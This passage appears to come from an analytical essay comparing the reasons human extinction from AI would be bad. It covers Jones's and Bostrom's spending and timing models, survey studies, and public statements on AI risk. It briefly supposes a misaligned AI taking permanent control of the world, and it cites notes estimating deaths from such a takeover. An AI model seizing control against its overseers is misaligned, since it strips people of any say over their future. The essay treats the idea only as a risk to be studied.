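Ord rejected this argument in an online reply. He pointed out that one can believe people matter equally whenever they live without concluding that the present generation must make vast sacrifices for future people. Most people think foreigners matter equally but still accept limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up for them. Some reasons for preventing extinction, such as the partnership between generations, don't involve adding up future lives. Ord also noted that his proposals are modest. In *The Precipice* he suggested that the world, which spent less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risk, raise that spending at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1 percent of output.

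One of the chapter's two authors replied that the objection applies only to the usual argument from the number of future lives. Other arguments may avoid extreme demands, but they don't establish how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending, and a finance ministry would need that figure. Ord seems right that someone can accept the lost-future argument without supporting extreme policies, but the limits that make his view reasonable come from outside that argument.

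### A larger sum from the same starting point

Even counting only people alive today can justify large spending on AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). If the risk occurs once in the next 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

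Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He grants that the analogy has limits, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up.

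He then builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a fixed period. The probability that it kills everyone is

> (1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−kx)

where δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is the amount spent and k is how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person keeps spending until another dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones tries one set of baseline values and then runs ten million simulations that draw values evenly from a range.

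| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across the simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in 65.1 percent of the simulations, and no spending is justified in 33.1 percent, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. If the other baseline assumptions are kept, the best level of spending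 is zero once the initial risk falls below about 0.24 percent. When Jones allows an initial risk of up to 10 percent, 86.5 percent of the simulations justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one has a similar effect.

These percentages are the share of Jones's chosen combinations of assumptions in which the spending is worthwhile, not the probability that it is. His least certain assumption is how effective the spending would be. Nobody knows whether a year of American GDP, roughly $28 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk, or whether AI safety could absorb 1 percent of GDP a year. Shulman and Thornley put current spending on avoiding AI catastrophes at less than $100 million a year, and 1 percent of American GDP is about 2,800 times that.

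The value of life used in these estimates may also not hold for risks this large. Agencies usually derive it from what people will pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger. Jones's model partly allows for this, because giving up more consumption makes each remaining dollar more valuable. Doubling the initial risk to 2 percent therefore raises the best level of spending only from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP.

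### Each death counts once

Both calculations treat harm as proportional to the expected number of deaths. Shulman and Thornley multiply expected deaths by a fixed sum, so a road program that saved the same 181,500 Americans one at a time over the same period would also be worth $1.27 trillion. Jones uses each person's own chance of dying, so the number of other people who die does not affect the result. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones states that he treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population. He adds that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that this feeling could justify more caution than his model implies.

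Neither calculation therefore gives extra weight to many deaths happening at once. Shulman and Thornley do suggest that preventing a death from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic might deserve a higher value than preventing a death on the road, as British and American officials have recommended for cancer deaths. But they suggest this because these are unpleasant ways to die, not because many people would die together, and they leave the adjustment out of their figures.

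Both calculations also leave out the lost future. Jones sets its value to zero in his main results, and Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test even when they count only Americans who were alive in 2025. Someone can therefore accept both calculations while rejecting Parfit's view of extinction and giving no extra weight to deaths that happen together, as in the Kaprun fire.

### Why a donor might still choose malaria nets

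A project can pass a government's cost-benefit test without being the best use of a donor's money. American agencies will pay $7 million or more to save a life because that reflects what Americans would pay to protect themselves. By the figure Thorstad uses, distributing malaria nets saves a life for roughly $5,000. A project that only just passes the government's test costs at least 1,400 times as much per life saved as the nets do.

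This comparison undervalues catastrophe prevention because Shulman and Thornley count only American lives. A global catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, and a donor has no reason to ignore those outside the United States. If the $400 billion package reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives on average, at $80,000 each. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost per life falls to $16,000. Saving a life with nets is still 16 times cheaper in the first case and 3 times cheaper in the second.

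AI work alone might do better than the whole package. The $10 billion for AI work would save two million lives if it were spent on nets instead. To match that, AI work would have to reduce the chance of five billion deaths by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. This is a much larger reduction than the 1 in 65,000 needed to pass the government's test.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the donor's way of counting to explain why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Saving eight million lives with nets would cost about $40 billion, whereas mathematicians who achieved this for $100 million would save lives at about $12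 each. However, nobody can check whether a theorem reduced the chance of extinction the way a donor can check whether nets reduce deaths, by comparing villages with and without them. The present-lives argument can make AI a donor's first choice only if the donor is confident that money reduces the risk enough.

### What present people stand to gain from AI

Advanced AI might also save the lives of the people it endangers. An argument based only on those lives has to count this possible benefit, which can justify accepting more risk. Jones's 2025 model does not cover whether to accept more risk, because it assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer.

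His earlier paper models when AI is worth the danger. In its first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, people should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for living standards 55 times as high. If the benefit of extra consumption levels off more quickly, which Jones thinks more plausible, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year without AI and finds less reason to take the risk. In one case, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15.

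Longer lives change the result far more than higher consumption. In the second model, AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start. With the more cautious view of consumption, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the limit rises to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", whereas consumption brings diminishing returns. His effective discount rate is 1 percent a year, and at that rate halving the death rate lengthens a person's expected life from 50 discounted years to about 67. This would justify a 25 percent risk of immediate death even with no increase in income. (The model also counts people born later, but the arithmetic is the same for one person.)

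Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further. He sets future generations aside and compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

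> (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years to the present 40, the limit is 33 percent.

Launching immediately may still be a mistake, because safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. Suppose it reduces the risk by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, people should launch at once if the initial risk is 10 percent, wait about eight months if it is 20 percent, and wait about nine years if it is 50 percent, by which time the risk would be down to 19 percent. Discounting later years, or valuing each additional year of life less than the one before, usually lengthens the wait. Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest once researchers could study the finished system, so he favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment.

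Bostrom says he is not making a policy recommendation, and his conclusions depend heavily on the medical gains. If doctors learned to slow aging without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer to launch it. His calculation is also linear in deaths, because he treats the chance of doom as the expected fraction of people killed. One critic objected that, by this reasoning, people should welcome a launch certain to kill almost 97 percent of them so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, and that his later models account for some of what it omits.

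The possible gains from AI weaken the case for delay much more than the case for safety research. About 170,000 people die each day, so if successful AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. The delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. Safety research that doesn't slow development avoids this loss, and it becomes more valuable as the potential benefits of AI increase, because it makes success more likely.

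## Examples and calculations that tell the three reasons apart

People can find out which of the three reasons matters most to them by considering events to which only one or two apply. The cases below assume today's population of eight billion and Nick Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

### Four cases

Suppose that everyone on Earth becomes permanently sterile overnight, but nobody dies any earlier because machines grow the food and nurse the last people in old age. There would be no early deaths to count, or to give extra weight for happening together. But humanity would die out in little more than a century, and its whole future would be lost. Someone who thinks this would be nearly as bad as an AI killing everyone must care mainly about the future, while someone who finds it sad but far less terrible is probably thinking of the killing. Many living people would also grieve for the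 children they could not have, and a planner would need to add that grief as a separate harm.

Suppose that everyone on Earth dies on the same day, but a self-sufficient settlement of 10,000 people on Mars survives and will go on growing. The eight billion deaths count in full, and so does any premium, but almost none of the future is lost if the settlers' descendants do as well as people on Earth would have done. Mogensen lists space settlements among the protections that humanity needs for long-term survival but doesn't yet have. Building one would not save anybody on Earth, so its value as a protection depends almost entirely on the future. Someone who counted only the people on Earth would rather spend the money on preventing the disaster.

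If the disaster killed the settlers too, the death toll would rise by one part in 800,000. Anyone who thinks this would make the disaster many times worse can't be relying on the number of deaths.

Humanity could also die out slowly. A poison in the environment might kill people separately, in different places and at different times, with too few children surviving to replace the dead, until nobody is left after a hundred years. Not counting those children, eight billion deaths in a century come to about 219,000 a day, less than a third more than the 170,000 people who die every day now. The future is lost just as in a sudden extinction, but people lose fewer years of life, since most of those alive today would be dead within a century anyway.

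Whether a premium applies to the slow extinction depends on what "together" means. No two people die in the same event, so someone who thinks the Kaprun fire was especially bad because it killed everyone at once has no reason to add a premium. But if the poisoning is a risk rather than a certainty, a planner who applies the γ formula to all the deaths in a possible outcome would give a slow extinction the same premium as a sudden one with the same toll. People who want the premium to reflect the horror of a sudden disaster therefore can't use the formula as economists usually apply it.

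Finally, an AI might take permanent control of the world while killing few people. Humanity would continue, perhaps for millions of years, but people would no longer decide anything important. There would be few deaths and little or no premium. How much of the future is lost depends on how the AI treats people and on whether the AI systems have lives worth living. If the future under its control had no value, the loss would be as great as in extinction.

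Surveys about AI risk often combine this last case with extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent from an audience at Harvard that answered a version of the same question before the event. The combined question suits the lost-future argument, but the present-lives argument requires the probability that everyone dies, which the question doesn't isolate. A 5 percent chance that everyone dies comes to 400 million expected deaths. If half of that 5 percent consists of takeovers with few deaths, the figure falls to about 200 million.

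Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what its developers intended) would kill a large fraction of humanity but probably not everyone. The notes, presented as speculative, also suggest that on typical worldviews it makes little practical difference whether the expected share killed is 25 percent or 90 percent. The difference between 2 billion and 7.2 billion deaths matters a great deal to someone who gives each death equal weight, but much less to someone who thinks most of the harm lies in losing control of the future.

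The table gives the numbers for each case and for an ordinary extinction. One separate death again counts as one unit, and so does each future life.

| Case | Deaths counted singly | Premium at γ = 1.2 | Lost future |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone at once | 8 billion | 757 billion | 10¹⁶ |
| Everyone becomes sterile | 0 | 0 | 10¹⁶ |
| Everyone on Earth dies, a settlement survives | 8 billion | 757 billion | Close to 0 |
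| Humanity dies out over a century | Up to 8 billion | 0 if "together" means in one event; up to 757 billion if it means in one possible outcome | Almost 10¹⁶ |
| AI takes permanent control and kills few | Few | Close to 0 | Up to 10¹⁶ |

Readers can test their own view of concentration by comparing the sudden extinction with the slow one, because both destroy the future. If the sudden one still seems worse after they allow for the years of life that the slow one spares, they give some weight to concentration in the everyday sense.

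### Matching the size of the lost future

Eight billion deaths that happen one at a time have a badness of eight billion. If they happen together, the formula gives (8 × 10⁹)^γ, which is larger by a factor of (8 × 10⁹)^(γ−1), or about 96 at γ = 1.2. Counting the lost future has a much greater effect, since 10¹⁶ lives is 1.25 million times eight billion.

A higher exponent can close the gap. To find it, set the factor equal to 1.25 million and take logarithms:

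> γ − 1 = ln(1.25 × 10⁶) / ln(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 14.04 / 22.80 ≈ 0.62

A planner who gives no weight to future people but has a γ of about 1.62 would therefore judge extinction to be as bad as a planner who counts 10¹⁶ future people and adds no premium would. An exponent of 1.62 is high, but it isn't far above the 1.37 needed to rank the Kaprun fire above that year's road deaths. At 1.62, the fire would count as much as about 3,500 separate deaths, or three and a half years of Austrian road deaths at the 2000 rate.

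The matching exponent depends on the number of future lives, and estimates of that number differ enormously. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who could ever be born, by Our World in Data's estimate. He also mentions far larger figures from Bostrom. The table also includes Carl Sagan's estimate and the 10¹⁶ figure.

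| Future lives lost | Multiple of eight billion | Matching γ | What the last 1% of deaths adds at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 10 | 1.10 | 1.1% |
| 500 trillion (Sagan) | 62,500 | 1.48 | 1.5% |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom) | 1.25 million | 1.62 | 1.6% |
| 625 quadrillion | 78 million | 1.80 | 1.8% |

The first estimate is less than a millionth of the last, but the matching exponent rises only from 1.10 to 1.80, because small changes in γ have huge effects at this scale. A planner who considers only the total badness of extinction could therefore replace almost any estimate of the future with a suitable premium.

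### The jump from 99 percent to everyone

The replacement fails when the planner compares extinction with a disaster that some people survive, as the last column of the table shows. Raising the share killed from 99 to 100 percent multiplies the badness by (100/99)^γ. At γ = 1.62, the last 80 million deaths add only 1.6 percent to the badness, hardly more than the 1 percent they add when all deaths count equally (γ = 1).

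On the lost-future argument, those deaths raise the badness from 7.92 billion to slightly more than 10¹⁶, about 1.26 million times as much, if the survivors of the smaller disaster would have recovered. Some people would never be born because recovery would take time, but this changes little. Bostrom's figure assumes a population of one billion. If a population of 80 million survivors grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach a billion in about 250 years, and the world would have missed about 1.6 billion lives of a hundred years each. Adding these to the badness of the smaller disaster lowers the factor to about 1.05 million.

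The chance of recovery matters far more. If the survivors had a one in ten chance of never rebuilding, the smaller disaster would destroy a tenth of the expected future, so extinction would be only about ten times as bad.

The formula alone would produce a jump of 1.26 million only if γ were about 1,400. Parfit's ranking of the two differences requires a smaller jump and needed a γ of only about 69. At γ = 1,400, two people dying together would count as much as a number of separate deaths with more than 400 digits, so no one could use that exponent to plan for anything else.

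Exponents that match the size of the lost future also make smaller disasters very important. With γ = 1.62, an event that killed half of humanity would be about a third as bad as one that killed everyone. If the premium is zero and the future contains 10¹⁶ lives, extinction is roughly 2.5 million times worse than the same event followed by a full recovery. Two planners who agree exactly on how bad extinction is can therefore disagree by a factor of hundreds of thousands on how bad it would be to lose half of humanity.

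### Why it matters that nobody is left to have children

About eight billion people will die over the next 130 years even if the daily number of deaths never rises. Mogensen similarly writes that billions will die, many horribly and too early, if humanity does not go extinct. He thinks the important difference from extinction is that other people will survive them.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner model two dangers. In each period, a person has a probability m of dying individually, and there is a probability M that everyone dies. Individual deaths happen at different times, and the births in between keep the species going. But a selfish person has no reason to distinguish between the two dangers. Their chance of being alive after t periods is (1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t, so a small rise in either probability lowers it by nearly the same amount.

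Suppose that each year everyone has a 1 percent chance of dying individually (m) and there is a 0.1 percent chance of extinction (M). A new danger then raises one of these chances by 0.9 percentage points. A person who cares about a family line should treat the two cases very differently. If births exactly replace individual deaths, the family's chance of surviving t years is (1 − M)^t, which doesn't depend on m.

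| Where the new danger falls | One person's chance of surviving a century | The family line's chance |
|---|---|---|
| On people separately, with births replacing the dead | 13% | 90% |
| On everyone together | 13% | 37% |

Each person's prospects are the same in both rows, but the family's future differs. This is a good reason to mind deaths happening together when they include everyone. It applies only when too few people are left to have children, so it doesn't involve a premium like the one in the γ formula. If 99 percent of people died in one day, the other 80 million could still repopulate the world.

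The lost-future argument also doesn't depend on deaths being sudden. In the sterility case, all births end without any early deaths, and in the slow extinction, they end without any two people dying in the same event. Simultaneous deaths matter to this argument only because they are one way to stop births.

A variation on Parfit's comparison confirms this. Suppose that 99 percent of people die and that the 80 million survivors are all too old to have children. Humanity's future is already lost, so if the survivors also died, the further loss would be 80 million deaths and whatever remained of their lives. Under a function like Bommier and Zuber's, which gives nearly all the weight to the last survivors, the survivors' deaths would still be the greater part of the catastrophe, but they would not be for someone who thinks it matters most whether humanity continues.

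Growiec and Prettner get the same result whether they add up the well-being of each generation or average it, as long as the population stays constant. Births can therefore matter in their model even if a larger population isn't better, but only if people care about what happens to their descendants. In a version based on the interests of genes, births make up for only part of the loss, because each child carries half of a parent's genes.

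In the model, people who come to believe that extinction is more likely have less reason to wait for future benefits, including the benefits of reducing the risk, so they invest less in prevention. This doesn't apply to measures that they expect to succeed, because those also lower the risk that was making them impatient. The effect is modest when the risk is small. An extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year adds about 0.1 percentage points to the rate at which people discount the future, and macroeconomic models commonly use a rate of around 5 percent.

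### Which reason people use

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the public. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. The researchers used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent killed or the one between 80 percent and everyone killed. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

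The British study had 1,251 participants, who each saw one of five versions. In the first, basic version, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and 50 of those 213, or 23 percent, found extinction uniquely bad. The second version replaced people with zebras. In the third, the catastrophe sterilized 80 or 100 percent of people without killing them. The fourth repeated the basic version but asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fifth, humanity would have a very long and much happier future, free of war and crime, unless everyone died.

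Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans. They also gave the basic and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The figures are the percentages of those who gave the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
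|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras killed | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People made sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People killed, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People killed, with a utopian future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the two public samples, every increase over the basic version was statistically significant except the American result for sterilization, which just missed the usual standard (p = 0.059). The students' increase was also significant, but the small increase among people focused on existential risk was not.

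Most people's answers to the basic version fit a simple count of the victims, since the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and the larger one kills 1.6 billion more. A moderate premium for concentration gives the same answer, because the formula makes the second difference greater only if γ is above about 3.1. At that exponent, the Kaprun fire would count as much as about six million separate deaths. The basic version therefore shows that few people spontaneously give the lost future great weight, but it can't show whether the rest add a premium for concentration. All the versions about killing people involve immediate deaths, so none of them tests the effect of spreading deaths out over time.

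Nobody dies in the sterilization version, so no catastrophe premium applies. If people then cared only about the lost future, nearly all of them should have found extinction uniquely bad, but fewer than half of the British participants and fewer than a third of the Americans did. Many of the rest may have been counting the people who would be unable to have children, since there are four times as many in the first 80 percent of the population as in the last 20. This suggests that they were still thinking about harm to individuals.

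Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder supports this, because in both countries it more than doubled the proportion who found extinction uniquely bad, but participants might also have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The utopian version is hard to compare with the basic one because it stated that humanity would recover after 80 percent of people died, while the basic version did not say whether it would. Some participants given the basic version may have doubted that civilization would recover. Such participants could care a great deal about the future and still think that most of the harm came with the first 80 percent of deaths.

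The utopian version also shows that people care about how good the lost future would have been. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, 78 percent said human extinction would be bad, and those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse. But when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, participants averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. People can apparently be persuaded to value a wonderful future without being convinced that adding happy lives is good in itself.

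The people focused on existential risk answered the basic version very differently. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it partly through the newsletter of the effective altruism movement, whose members were probably familiar with Parfit's example. Still, the result suggests that campaigners and the public often have different reasons for agreeing that extinction would be terrible.

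### How likely extinction must be to come first

People also disagree with campaigners about how large the risk of extinction must be to deserve priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 185 Americans and 143 people in China estimated the chance of extinction over about the next hundred years and said how high it would have to be for reducing it to become society's very highest priority.

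| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance required for it to be the top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Share who required a higher chance than they estimated | 71% | 64% |

These surveys took place in 2022 and 2023, so people's estimates may have changed since. The required chances are harder to explain. A 30 percent chance that eight billion people die amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, without counting future people.

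In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would need to be to become the top priority. Half of the participants first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first lowered the median chance required for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent.

The median answer of 9.5 percent is still far higher than any of the three reasons would suggest. Even someone who would put the city first only if its loss were certain would be giving top priority to a million expected deaths, and a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction has the same expected toll. At γ = 1.2, a chance of about 1 in 48,000 would be as bad as the certain loss of the city, and if 10¹⁶ future lives count, a chance of 1 in 10 billion would be enough. The median answer is 760 times the largest of these figures. The formula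 gives an answer that high only if γ is at most about 0.26, compared with the estimate of 0.84 from Rheinberger's road-accident study.

People probably aren't so accepting of catastrophes. They may think that a government's "very highest priority" should be something reasonably likely to happen, however many people it would kill. Psychophysical numbing may also play a part. In either case, the required chances are weak evidence of which reason people find most convincing.

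Although the question about the city changed the required chance, it didn't make participants more willing to direct limited resources away from healthcare, education and other current needs towards preventing extinction. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its consequences. The training had no significant effect on the required chance or on participants' priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent.

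How highly people rank extinction risk depends heavily on how they are asked. When asked only about extinction risk, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. They thought the world spent 2 percent of its income on this and should spend 11 percent (both medians). But when a different group of 251 Americans ranked it against seven other aims, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and reducing car crashes. This ranking doesn't match a simple count of deaths. The participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, which implies 400 million expected deaths, far more than reducing homelessness could prevent.

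The reasons people chose from a list are more revealing. The ones they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first two concern what comes after the deaths, although neither requires adding up future lives.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested this directly in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. They offered participants a choice between, for example, a humanity of one million people at a time for 300,000 years and one of a billion at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and the total happiness were the same, so someone who only added up lives would be indifferent. Participants preferred the longer future with fewer people at a time. This was only a first study, but it suggests that when people think about the lost future, many value humanity's continuation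 for its own sake, as Frick does, and are not thinking of 10¹⁶ future lives.

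## Which reason supports the claims made about AI

Survey participants may not know which reason persuades them. A published argument is easier to examine, because a reader can remove one of its reasons and see whether the conclusion still follows.

Suppose someone writes that AI could kill eight billion people in one day and end human history, so governments should spend $10 billion on preventing it. The eight billion deaths are enough to justify the spending, even without the claims that they would happen in one day and end human history. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the spending is worthwhile for the United States alone if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. The argument would depend heavily on the end of human history if the writer had concluded instead that governments should put preventing extinction above everything else they do.

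This deletion test shows which reasons a conclusion needs, but its author may care more about other reasons. For example, a longtermist (someone who thinks effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions) can make an argument that counts only living people. The reasons can also substitute for each other, so a conclusion that holds when any one is removed may still fail when two are removed.

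### Statements that give no reason

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists as well as leading AI researchers. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was kept short to open up discussion. The statement gives no reason for the priority, and including one would probably have meant fewer signatures.

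The signatories gave no reason for their request, so we can only ask which reasons would be enough to support it. The request was modest. They wanted AI placed "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The present-lives argument can support that on its own, since a 1 percent chance that everyone dies comes to 80 million expected deaths, about the toll of the Spanish flu.

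The lost-future argument would also be enough to support the statement, but it fits the wording less well. Someone who counted 10¹⁶ future lives would put extinction far above a pandemic from which humanity recovers, not alongside it. This is only weak evidence about what the signatories thought, since some may have meant pandemics and wars that nobody survives.

A 2025 statement went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence and citing "potential human extinction". The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported that over 2,000 people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Such a varied group probably don't agree about the value of adding happy lives, and they don't have to, because people can support the ban out of fear for their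 children or for the next billion years.

### Claims about the people who would die

In announcing his resignation, Jacob Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "Our lives" refers to people now alive, so his complaint doesn't depend on the value of future generations. It also doesn't depend on giving extra weight to deaths that happen at once, because it is wrong to gamble with people's lives whether they would die together or separately.

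Coxon also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to develop such systems, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains. None of the three reasons captures this objection. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the other people on the road. Companies could similarly wrong people by exposing them to a risk they never agreed to, even if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harm.

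Evan Hubinger's reply, that "AI could kill all humans", also mentions only the deaths. He thinks the chance of this within a decade is at least 10 percent, which makes the expected toll at least 800 million. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die of everything else in that time. So on his estimate AI is a greater danger to people now alive than all other causes of death combined, even without counting future generations or adding a premium for catastrophe. This conclusion depends on the estimate, though. At a 1 percent chance, the expected toll falls to 80 million, or about 16 months of ordinary deaths.

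In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues more generally that "The more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He compares an AI catastrophe, which could kill eight billion people, with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals.

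The rule may sound like catastrophe aversion, but ordinary expected deaths already imply it. Let c be the largest number of expected deaths that a planner is willing to ignore. A risk of d deaths is then negligible only if its probability is below

> c/d

and this bar falls as d rises. A planner who uses the γ formula replaces d with d to the power γ. Going from seven deaths to eight billion lowers the bar by a factor of 1.1 billion if every death counts equally, 74 billion at γ = 1.2 and 41 million at γ = 0.84. The last of these planners is catastrophe accepting and can still agree with every word of Price's rule.

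Price's own numbers allow more risk than the rule suggests. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, although engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the real chance was nearer 1 in 100. For AI, Price offers commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. NASA's target meant 0.00007 expected deaths per launch, and the chance of AI killing everyone would have to be about 1 in 114 trillion to match it.

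Price also mentions the future of the biosphere, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He concludes that people who want to dismiss the risk need much better evidence than people who want to examine it, because wrongly dismissing it would be much worse than examining it needlessly. This supports investigating AI extinction risk but doesn't show that it should rank first, and Price also wants governments to deal with AI's immediate harms. By the same reasoning, equally little evidence would justify examining any other danger that might kill everyone.

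William MacAskill has done as much as anyone to promote longtermism, but in March 2025 he made an argument that doesn't use it. In the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), he used the official $10 million value of a statistical life to calculate that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. (With 330 million Americans, the product is $3.3 trillion.) The calculation doesn't count future people or give extra weight to deaths that happen together.

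Other participants doubted that the official value could be used this way. Christopher Clay thought it reflected a government's wish to avoid blame more than what the public wants, and pointed out that far more is spent on saving a life in air travel than on saving one from disease. Either catastrophe aversion or fear of bad publicity could explain that pattern, since air crashes kill many people at once. Tremlett called the official value a yardstick for choosing between much smaller investments, and remarked that the government would spend far more than this on a few hostages. These are good reasons to distrust the size of MacAskill's figure, but they don't make it an argument about the future.

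### Posner's mixed figure

Richard Posner's estimate that preventing extinction in 2100 would be worth $336 quadrillion is harder to assign to one reason, because it includes an allowance for horror. Replacing his $28 million per life with the Environmental Protection Agency's $8 million removes that allowance and lowers the total to $96 quadrillion.

For most purposes this makes no difference. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $96 billion at the lower value and $336 billion at the higher one. Only a measure that cost between those two amounts would need catastrophe aversion to justify it.

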